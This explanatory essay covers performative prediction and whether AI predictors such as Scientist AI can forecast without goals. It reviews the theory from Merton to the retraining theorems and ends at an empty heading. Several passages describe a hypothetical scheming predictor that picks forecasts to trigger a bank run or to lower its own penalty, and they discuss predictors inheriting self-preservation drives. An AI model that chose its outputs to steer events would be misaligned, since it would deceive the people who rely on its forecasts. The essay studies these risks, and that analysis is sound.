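# When a predictor's outputs change what it predicts

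## Forecasts that can and cannot change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) distinguishes forecasts that can change what they predict from those that cannot. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can make the bank insolvent. Merton's example is the fictional Last National Bank, which in 1932 is healthy and has plenty of assets it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, two dozen factory workers queue at the tellers' windows because they have heard that the bank is failing. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the queue gives the other depositors a good reason to join it, and the bank fails within two days. Merton adds that it would have survived for many years without the rumour.

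A *predictor* is a system that outputs a forecast, usually a probability or a number, and takes no other action. Its *target* is the quantity or event that the forecast is about and is later scored against. A domain is *isolated* if publishing a forecast does not change the target, and *reflexive* if people or systems react to forecasts in ways that change it. Comets and eclipses belong to an isolated domain, while bank failures, share prices, elections and traffic belong to reflexive ones. Machine-learning researchers call prediction in a reflexive domain *performative prediction*.

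A forecast that caused an outcome looks the same afterwards as one that only anticipated it, so it takes some care to tell which kind of domain one is in. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs separates the two by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, gives her harder material and more encouragement, and sees her do well. The belief helped produce that result if the pupil would have done badly under a teacher who thought her mediocre. If she would have done just as well, the belief only reflected her ability.

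Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested this in an elementary school and described their results in 1968. They told the teachers that a test had identified certain children who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had chosen the children at random, about a fifth of the pupils. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest, according to a summary reproduced in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023). The paper also cites a later review that cautions against overstating the size of such effects.

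A forecast can be reflexive without determining the outcome. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011), the philosopher Matthew Kopec counts a prediction as at least weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event at all. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses favor him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and the announcement brings out 18 extra people to vote for him. Smith now needs all ten tosses to win, so the broadcast has raised Jones's chance from about 0.1% to about 99.9%. Reflexivity in this sense comes in degrees. It also depends on how a forecast circulates, since Smith would almost certainly have won if the analyst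 had told only a colleague.

Merton thought such effects were peculiar to human affairs. He was roughly right that they depend on people, since somebody has to react to the forecast, but the target can be physical. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of climate forecasts, which shape policies that affect the weather. A forecast of tomorrow's rain may lead people to take umbrellas, but it doesn't affect the rain. Forecasts have less chance to change their targets over short periods, and some forecasters of Covid-19 cases relied on this. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that these forecasters kept to short horizons, over which they expected new public health measures to make little difference to the figures.

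### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Reactions to a forecast can push the target towards the forecast or away from it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This forecast is self-fulfilling. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, so the forecast is self-defeating. Merton called a self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed the subject only in a footnote.

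A forecast can make its predicted outcome more or less likely, depending on whether people want to act like others or differently from them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides actors into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If they expect others to withdraw their money, it is safer to withdraw too, so a forecast of a run makes one more likely. Drivers are hermits. They take the side road if they expect a crowd on the main road, so a forecast of congestion there reduces it. A single authority can also make a predicted outcome less likely by acting on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing or start a vaccination programme, after which many of the predicted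 cases never occur.

That Covid forecast will look wrong afterwards, even if cases would have risen as predicted had nobody acted. A self-fulfilling forecast looks like a success, and King and Mertens see this as much of the problem, because the forecaster, human or machine, gets no error signal. Merton had made a similar complaint about the prophet who cites the course of events as proof that he was right.

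King and Mertens take predictive policing as an example. Software predicts that an area will see a lot of crime, the police send extra patrols there, and they record more crime than they otherwise would have. The amount of crime people commit may not have changed. But if the software is forecasting recorded crime, the forecast has changed what it predicts, and it will look accurate when checked against the police records.

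### Private and public predictions

All these effects require someone to receive the forecast, so the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions from public ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a private prediction has no causal power, whereas a public prediction can alter the course of events. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, where the price depends partly on the price that suppliers expect. An economist who understood the market perfectly could correctly predict next season's price if she kept the prediction to herself. If she published it, suppliers who believed her might revise their expectations, and the actual price could then differ from her forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani used a fixed-point theorem to show that some other forecast could still be correct after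 publication, contrary to the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 view that publication necessarily spoils an economic forecast.

A forecast can change what it predicts without being published. If a hospital shows a patient's predicted risk of heart disease only to her doctor, the doctor may still change her treatment, and with it her chance of falling ill. Perdomo treats health predictions of this sort as a central case of performative prediction. King and Mertens say the effect starts when a person or an artificial system treats the prediction as credible enough to rely on. On their view, a forecast with one reader can be as reflexive as one broadcast to the public.

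### Training on fixed data

Engineers build most modern predictors by fitting a statistical model to records. To forecast rain, they collect a dataset that lists, for each past day, the conditions at noon (pressure, wind, humidity) and whether it rained by evening. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine the probability of rain it outputs for given conditions. A *loss* is a formula that assigns each output a penalty, which is larger the further the output is from the actual outcome. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to reduce the average penalty over the dataset.

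In symbols, write θ for the parameters, z for a single case and D for the process that generates the cases. The quantity that training tries to make small is the *risk*:

Risk(θ, D) = the average of loss(θ; z) over cases z drawn from D

Training changes the model's parameters θ but not the data distribution D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the usual theory of machine learning assumes D stays the same whatever the model predicts. In Perdomo's more general set-up, this is the special case where engineers could swap any predictor for any other and still see the same distribution of data.

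The assumption covers both past data and future outcomes. A stored archive cannot change while engineers fit a model to it, since no output of the rain model will change the weather of 1998. But the engineers want the model for days that have not happened yet, and for those days the assumption is an empirical claim that outcomes will come from the same process whichever model is in use. The claim is true for rain but false for the video platform, because next month's record of who watched what depends on which videos this month's model recommended. If the platform then *retrains*, meaning that it fits the model again to data produced while an earlier version was in use and deploys the result, the effects of old predictions become part of the new training data.

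Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a model that can affect what it predicts can reach a low loss in two ways. It can fit existing conditions better, which is ordinary learning, or its deployment can change the target into something easier to predict, which they call *steering*.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

People who pay for forecasts have long had to work out how to reward a forecaster so that she reports what she really thinks. A *scoring rule* assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. The rule is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. This guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

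The Brier score, a standard choice for yes-or-no events, is strictly proper. It assigns a forecast f, a number between 0 and 1, a penalty of (f − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Her expected penalty for any report is 0.7 times the penalty if it rains plus 0.3 times the penalty if it stays dry.

| Reported chance of rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
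|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports honestly. The same holds for any belief q, because the expected penalty for reporting f is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², and the squared term vanishes when f = q. The other term, q(1 − q), reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

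Scoring rules are used to train machines as well as to pay experts. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use the negative of this score as the loss when training large language models. Studying what a scoring rule rewards therefore often shows what a training process rewards.

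The algebra above assumes that q does not depend on f. In an early paper on scoring rules, McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Boeken and colleagues, who quote the passage, find that most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. It holds for rain, but in the case of the Last National Bank, q changes when f does, so the forecaster can affect the term q(1 − q).

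### What counts as a goal

Whether a predictor would take advantage of this depends on how it produces its outputs. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a proposed design for safe AI, the *oracle*, which makes forecasts about the world but "does not autonomously pursue goals". A system has a goal if it selects its outputs because of their effects, whether or not it is conscious or wants things the way a person does. An output can also have effects without being selected for them. A barometer's falling needle may send a fishing fleet home, but the needle falls because the air pressure falls, and it would do so even if nobody were looking.

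Two systems could each publish a 95% probability that a certain bank will fail this week, but for different reasons. The first does so because the bank's accounts resemble those of banks that failed in the past. The second chooses 95% from all the figures it could publish because that figure sets off a run, which makes failure nearly certain and therefore easy to score well on. Both forecasts cause the same run, but only the second system has a goal, because it chose its figure in order to cause the run.

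A rough way to tell the two systems apart is to keep their forecasts sealed until the week is over. The system that goes by the accounts will still output 95%, but the other no longer has a reason to, because a sealed forecast can't affect the bank. The test is only rough because an honest forecaster who allows for her readers' reactions would also give a different figure if it were sealed, since a bank is less likely to fail when nobody has been warned about it. From outside, it can be hard to distinguish a forecaster who allows for her influence from one who chooses a forecast in order to have that influence.

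A system's output can affect its target without that effect reaching the signal that trains the system. Even if the effect does reach the signal, the system may not be choosing its outputs because of it. The traffic service's forecasts do fill roads, but whether the resulting jams enter its training data depends on what its engineers collect. Even if the jams are included, that would not show that the service forecasts clear roads in order to fill them. A weather model's forecasts don't affect the weather, so no such effect can enter its training or influence which forecast it chooses. People often cite weather models as proof that a system can predict well without having goals, but it is unclear how much that proof depends on the forecasts having no effect on the weather.

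## What a weather model without goals does and does not prove

Researchers who want to build a powerful AI system that only makes predictions have to show that such a system is possible, and the quickest way is to point to an existing predictor without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning pioneer and founder of the research organisation LawZero, is developing one such design, called Scientist AI. When he discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, the host, Rob Wiblin, compared it to a weather model, which "doesn't care what the weather is" and only tries to predict it. Bengio did not dispute the comparison and said his talks had focused on predictors with no hidden goals.

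Bengio and his colleagues usually take their own example from physics. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares the predictor he has in mind to the laws of physics, which make predictions without preferring any outcome. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, conclude that prediction without preference must be possible, since a simulator based on the laws of nature would be an example of it. A weather model is roughly such a simulator. In steps, the argument runs:

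1. A weather model forecasts well.
2. A weather model has no goals, because it does not select its forecasts for the effects they will have.
3. So a system can forecast well without having goals.
4. Forecasting harder subjects, such as wars or drug trials, does not require goals either.
5. So a system could forecast those subjects well without having goals.

The argument is sound through step 3, since one counterexample refutes the claim that every good predictor has goals. Step 4 is a separate premise, and weather models lend it little support because they forecast only weather. Even if step 4 is true, step 5 means only that such a system could exist, not that training would produce one. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. They argue that neither a network with random initial parameters nor the ideal scientist it is meant to resemble in the end has coherent goals, but that training might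 give it some along the way.

### Why weather models have no goals

Traditional weather models compute the atmosphere's future state from physical equations. People wrote those equations down, so no training process could have given the model a goal. Newer models are neural networks, which, according to UC Santa Cruz, use past weather to predict what follows a given weather pattern. They are more like Scientist AI because they are trained, and training could in principle have given them a goal.

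Whether weather models have goals depends partly on what counts as a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. In their view, an ordinary classifier has no such preference, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does. A weather service might reasonably build such a model, because missing a storm is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If engineers doubled the logarithmic penalty on days when a storm arrived, the best output for a storm with a 30% chance would be about 46%. The model would then be biased toward exaggerating the risk of storms, but it would not be selecting forecasts for their effects.

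Besides goals, a weather model lacks other things that could make an AI system dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires three things together: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A weather model can only output numbers, has no preference about the weather, and has knowledge only of the atmosphere. Its harmlessness is therefore weak evidence that a system would be safe if it knew far more, including how people would react to its forecasts.

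Another difference is that records of air pressure contain no goals, whereas human writing is full of them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that language models inherit drives such as self-preservation from being trained to imitate people. If he is right, a system can pick up goals from learning to predict, even if its predictions never affect anything. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues instead that a model that predicts what a goal-seeking character will do need not share the character's goals. Fornasiere and colleagues take a position between these two, saying that a language model is not goal-directed as a model of its training text, but that engineers can easily make it so through further training or the software they build around it. Weather models can't settle this disagreement, because their data contain no people to imitate.

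### What a good record cannot show

A weather model that merely predicts and one that schemes to lower its penalty would have the same record of accurate forecasts if both had the same information. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The plain model estimates the chance and publishes 70%. The scheming model considers every figure it could publish, works out what would happen after each, and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty. Since forecasts don't affect the rain, the chance stays at 70% whichever figure it considers, and under a strictly proper scoring rule it does best to publish 70% too. The same is true every day, so even ten thousand accurate forecasts are no evidence about which model produced them.

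This assumes that the scheming model's goal is the best score on each forecast taken separately. If its goal were a good average over twenty years, it might publish some bad forecasts now to try to get the weather service to buy better instruments, which would make its later forecasts easier. The forecasts still wouldn't affect tomorrow's rain, but they could affect the instruments and therefore later scores, so the domain would no longer be fully isolated for that system.

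A good forecasting record cannot show that a weather model has no goals, so people's confidence that it has none must come from knowing how engineers build it. A traditional model contains no step that works out how its readers will react, and anyone who reads the code can check this. Checking for such a step is much harder in a large neural network trained on text, because its workings are spread over billions of parameters. Calling the network a predictor doesn't help much. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that any language model can be described as "merely" predicting the next token, so we learn little about a system from that description. The commenter adds that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, which no weather model has any use for.

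### Influence, feedback and selection

Weather models cannot affect the weather, but that is not the only reason they lack goals. Suppose engineers use the same architecture and training method as a neural weather model, but train it once on thirty years of share prices instead of the weather archive, then publish its forecasts. Traders act on them and prices move, so the model now works in a reflexive domain. This creates no new reason for the model to have a goal, because its training ended before it published anything. Every adjustment to its parameters reduced the penalty on old prices, which its outputs could not change, so a tendency to publish forecasts that move the market would not have improved its score.

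Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* about any predictor trained on a fixed dataset. They say that influence over the target is a reason to be careful about what one publishes, but does not by itself give the predictor an incentive to seek goals. A predictor could account for its own influence without having goals. The market model might learn from the archive that prices usually fall after a well-known analyst turns pessimistic, and then allow for a similar reaction to its own forecasts without choosing forecasts to cause that reaction.

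Bengio and colleagues think a predictor such as the market model is very unlikely to learn by accident to steer what it predicts. They argue that reliably reaching an improbable outcome takes many coordinated outputs, which training will not find without some signal of which attempts come closer. This is plausible for a plan to manipulate prices over months, but less so for a single output that happens to distort them. The argument is also about what training would probably produce, and people would still have to test it on real systems.

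Three conditions that are easy to run together therefore need to be kept apart:

- **Influence:** the output affects the target.
- **Feedback:** that effect reaches the training signal, meaning any information that determines how the model is adjusted or which version survives.
- **Selection:** the system selects its output because of the effect.

The table applies them to four systems.

| System | Influence | Feedback | Selection |
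|---|---|---|---|
| Printed table of eclipses | No | No, since nothing is trained | No |
| Weather model trained on archives | No, for next week's weather | No | No |
| Market model trained once on old prices | Yes, if traders act on it | No, unless engineers retrain it or compare versions on live results | Its training gives it no reason to |
| Recommender trained continually on users' clicks | Yes | Yes | Possible, depending on the learning algorithm |

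The market model is the informative case because its forecasts influence prices, but those prices don't feed back into its training. Engineers could easily introduce feedback by accident. Suppose a firm trains ten versions on the same archive, publishes forecasts from each for a month, and keeps the one with the lowest error. If one version happened to push prices towards its own forecasts, the firm would be more likely to keep it. The live prices would have determined which version the firm kept, even though no algorithm used them to adjust a parameter. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection in their design, along with more obvious kinds of reward.

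The recommender also has feedback, but feedback does not guarantee selection for making users more predictable. Suppose engineers retrain it every night on that day's clicks. The fitting procedure takes the data as given and looks for the parameters that match it best. It does not test whether different recommendations would have produced clicks that were easier to predict. A different algorithm might try several ways of recommending videos, measure the prediction error of each, and keep the one with the lowest error. That algorithm would reward any tendency to make users more predictable, even if its designers only wanted accurate predictions.

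Selection can also occur without feedback. A trader who owns shares in a company could use the market model to predict how the price would respond to each of several possible forecasts, then publish the one predicted to raise it most. The trader and the model together would be a system that selects forecasts for their effects, even though no further training had changed the model.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with a physical simulator. They write that a predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to select outputs that make themselves come true. A weather model's forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect whether it rains, so the model's good behaviour there doesn't show how a predictor would behave when its outputs do affect what it predicts.

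### Isolation depends on the target and the time span

Isolation is a property of a particular target over a particular time, even though weather as a whole seems isolated and finance reflexive. A hurricane forecast does not change the storm's path over the next three days, so a model that forecasts the path works in an isolated domain. But the forecast does change how many people leave the coast, and so how many of them die. A model that used the same satellite images to forecast deaths would work in a reflexive domain, because a high forecast might persuade officials to evacuate more towns.

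Ordinary temperature forecasts have effects of this kind every day. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, notes that airlines, food-processing plants and electrical utilities plan around them. One extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can raise demand on a city's power grid by hundreds of megawatts, and a utility that arranges the extra supply a day ahead can save tens of thousands of dollars. So a forecast of tomorrow's high can affect which power stations run, though not the temperature.

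Crosier's own study compares official forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on the next day's high temperature. In five years of data from seven American cities, the market's implied forecast after an hour of trading had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast. He also found that between its updates, the leading American forecast, the National Blend of Models, moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

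Forecasting the price of a Kalshi contract is different from forecasting the temperature. Traders can read a price forecast and trade on it, so the forecast could change the price it predicts. Crosier finds that the market does not react to new official weather forecasts, apparently because prices already reflect the information in them. This finding might not apply to a forecast that contained information new to traders. Even when people can react to a forecast, researchers need to measure how much they do.

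Over decades, forecasts can affect the weather they predict, as in Perdomo's example of climate forecasts that shape policy. Climate scientists partly avoid this problem by making their projections conditional on a given path of emissions. A projection of how much warming would follow from that path can stay true even if it persuades governments to take another one. An unconditional forecast of the temperature in 2080 could turn out wrong because governments acted on it.

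The target may also be an instrument's reading, which people can change without changing the weather. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded two strange evening jumps in temperature, of 4°C on April 6, 2026 and 5°C on April 15. Each reached the day's highest reading. The airport relies on the station to operate safely, but the betting site Polymarket was also using it to settle bets on the daily high in Paris.

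According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64°F, and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual wager, and an analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather service filed a formal complaint of tampering. People on online forums suggested that somebody had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were still investigating when NPR published its story on April 23, so it had not been established that anyone heated the sensor or that the trader was involved.

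If someone did heat the sensor to win the bet, the market's own forecast gave them the motive. A $119 stake that returns $21,517 in total implies that the market put the chance of such a high reading at about 0.5%. In that case the forecast was self-defeating, because the low probability made the payoff large. But a predictor that only outputs numbers can't heat a sensor unless a person acts on those numbers.

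Polymarket has since switched to a station at another Paris airport. In August, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reported that Kalshi would use the Weather Company's data to verify the outcomes of some of its weather markets. The article described the weather as something people have very little control over, which is true of the air over a city, but a single thermometer is much easier to influence.

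### Whether competence brings wanting

A more general objection to the weather example is that it is too easy. Perhaps systems with modest abilities can do without goals, but more capable ones can't. Nate Soares argued for a view of this kind in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). AI systems were then poor at long projects and showed few signs of wanting anything, which he thought were more or less the same fact.

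Soares uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, without any claim about feelings or internal states. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. Long real-world projects go wrong in ways that nobody can list in advance, so a system that reliably completes them must keep finding new routes to the same end. Soares adds that this end may differ from the one its designers trained it for, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

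The argument applies most plainly to systems that act. Suppose one AI system has to get a bridge built within three years, and another has to forecast whether the bridge will be finished on time. If a flood washes away the foundations, the builder has to find another way to finish the bridge, while the forecaster only has to lower its probability. The forecaster can do its job well whether or not anyone ever finishes the bridge, so skill at the job doesn't require it to prefer either outcome. If it did come to care about its score, it would have reason to prefer a predictable world, whether that meant a finished bridge or an abandoned one, because an event with a 95% chance has a lower expected penalty than one with a 50% chance.

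Forecasting is harder to distinguish from acting when the forecast is difficult. To estimate whether a new drug will work, a system might need to search databases, run simulations, decide what to look up next and change its approach when a search fails, which looks like a long task with obstacles. Bengio and colleagues discuss the worry that competitive AI systems will have to be active in this way. They propose that separate code, which people can inspect, should direct the searching, while the predictor only supplies probabilities. The complete system would then pursue an answer, which counts as pursuing something in Soares's sense, but its predictor would not have to pursue anything. The actions that the code allowed would determine whether the system could gain anything by changing the outcome of the drug trial.

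Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the main claim in the comments on Soares's post. He argued that a system might be very good at identifying which action would achieve X, and equally good at identifying which would achieve Y when asked about that instead, and that it would be odd to say it wanted either. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he did not think the length of their tasks was the main reason. He thought a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that has consistently accompanied it. A predictor's reward is its score, and a predictor scored on live outcomes in a reflexive domain could raise its score by steering those outcomes.

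## Theorems on whether a public forecast can come true

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast spoils it. Many of his contemporaries hoped to predict the economy's course with the new statistics of the 1920s. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he replied that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did.

The argument has a gap, because a forecast might change the outcome to the one it predicts. In separate papers in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani pointed this out for price forecasts, and the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon did so for election forecasts. An election forecast can draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

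Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses half a point to an underdog effect for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because she will then get 55%. But if he publishes 56.7%, she loses 3.3 points and gets 56.7%. With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the correct forecast would be 70%. In both cases, to be right, the pollster has to publish a different number from the one he would forecast privately.

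### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

Simon's proof that such a number exists is short when the forecast is a single number. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. R is the *response function*, and a forecast with R(p) = p is a *fixed point*, meaning it is still correct after its publication has affected the outcome.

If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast p never makes the outcome R(p) jump, then at least one forecast comes true when published. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the gap R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some p, and there R(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

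Votes come in whole numbers, so no election has a strictly continuous response to a forecast. This hardly matters if each voter reacts independently and the true response stays within a vote or so of a smooth curve, but the jump can be large when one person acts on a threshold. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose forecast risk of a disease is at least 20%, and one patient has a 30% chance of falling ill without treatment and a 10% chance with it. Any forecast of 20% or more leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%, while any lower forecast leaves the true risk at 30%. No forecast can be correct for this patient, so Morgenstern's claim holds in this case.

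Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that she would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her, since each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. He describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work to farm prices, in which an imperfect public forecast keeps the price from ever settling. In his own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and the forecaster needs to know less. If enough people are hermits, like drivers who avoid a crowded road, she can make a correct public forecast without knowing how far people believe her, provided she could have made a correct private one. If nearly all of them are trackers, like depositors in a bank run, and fully believe her, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one was possible.

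Later economists disagreed about how general the 1954 result was. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. The 1954 theorem also doesn't establish how many fixed points there are. If a bank survives when people expect it to and fails when they don't, there are at least two, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one over another.

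### From one forecast to a trained model

A modern predictor makes separate forecasts for thousands of people, and its engineers choose its parameters θ rather than each forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) adapted the theory to this setting in the paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. They replaced the response function with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases engineers will see after deploying the model with parameters θ. The map depends only on the current parameters, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

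How strongly a model influences its data is the map's *sensitivity*, ε. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. A sensitivity of zero means that the data distribution is the same for every model, as in weather forecasting.

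Perdomo and colleagues then separate two ways in which a model can be the best. With Risk(θ, D) again standing for a model's average penalty on data from D:

- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the data that θₛ produces. In symbols, θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.
- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better when each is scored on the data it produces itself. In symbols, θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

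Their example is a biased coin that responds to forecasts. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. Suppose engineers start by forecasting 60%. They find the coin lands heads 62.5% of the time, so they publish 62.5%, find 63.1%, and after a few more rounds settle at 63.3%. That forecast is correct and performatively stable, but it does not have the lowest penalty. The table scores three forecasts with the squared penalty used earlier.

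| Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Expected penalty on data from the stable forecast | Expected penalty on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.2333 | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| 70% (optimal) | 65% | 0.2367 | 0.2300 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by five points, but it has the lowest penalty because exaggerating the coin's bias makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

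### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put their distinction between learning and steering into an equation. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation holds because the two added terms cancel. Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the bracket. When the coin's forecaster moves from 63.3% to 70%, the first term rises by 0.0044 and the bracket contributes −0.0067, so the total falls by 0.0022.

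Retraining works only on the first term because each round takes the latest data as given, as with the recommender retrained every night. To reach 70%, engineers would have to try different forecasts and compare the resulting penalties, or model the coin's response and choose the forecast accordingly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) say in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in performative prediction generally, a learner has to anticipate its own effects to minimise its true risk, and that retraining until the model stops changing leads only to stability.

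Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, engineers can collect data under the current model, refit, and see whether they get the same model back. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that certifying an optimal model means comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce. To get those data, somebody has to deploy the other models or work out how people would respond to them.

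### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model from any starting point. It uses two properties of the loss. The first, *strong convexity*, measures how sharply the penalty rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Its size is γ, and a large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly. The second, *smoothness*, concerns how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Its size is β. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

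ε < γ/β

The proof starts with two different models, θ and φ. Retraining each model once produces G(θ) and G(φ).

1. Deploying θ instead of φ moves the data by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ.
2. That shift in the data changes the slope of the average loss, at any given model, by at most β times as much.
3. At G(φ), the slope is zero on the data from φ, because G(φ) is the best fit to them. So on the data from θ, the slope there is at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ.
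4. Strong convexity means that a model with a small slope must be close to the best fit. The distance between G(φ) and G(θ) is therefore at most εβ/γ times the distance between θ and φ.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round brings the two models closer together. Such a map is a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds shrink the initial error about a thousandfold. The coin's forecast settled so quickly because its ratio is a quarter.

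Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. In another, the loss is linear in the parameter and so not strongly convex. A stable point exists at 0, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between −1 and 1, however weak the model's influence.

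Weak influence also limits how much a forecaster could gain by steering outcomes. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This bound loosens as the influence ε grows, and Miller and colleagues find that a stable model can have very high risk on the data it gives rise to.

Strong influence also makes stable models hard to find. If the loss has both properties and the map is continuous, but ε exceeds γ/β, a stable model still exists as long as the parameters are confined to a bounded range. But Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard, which puts it among the problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it.

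### Strong influence and stable signals

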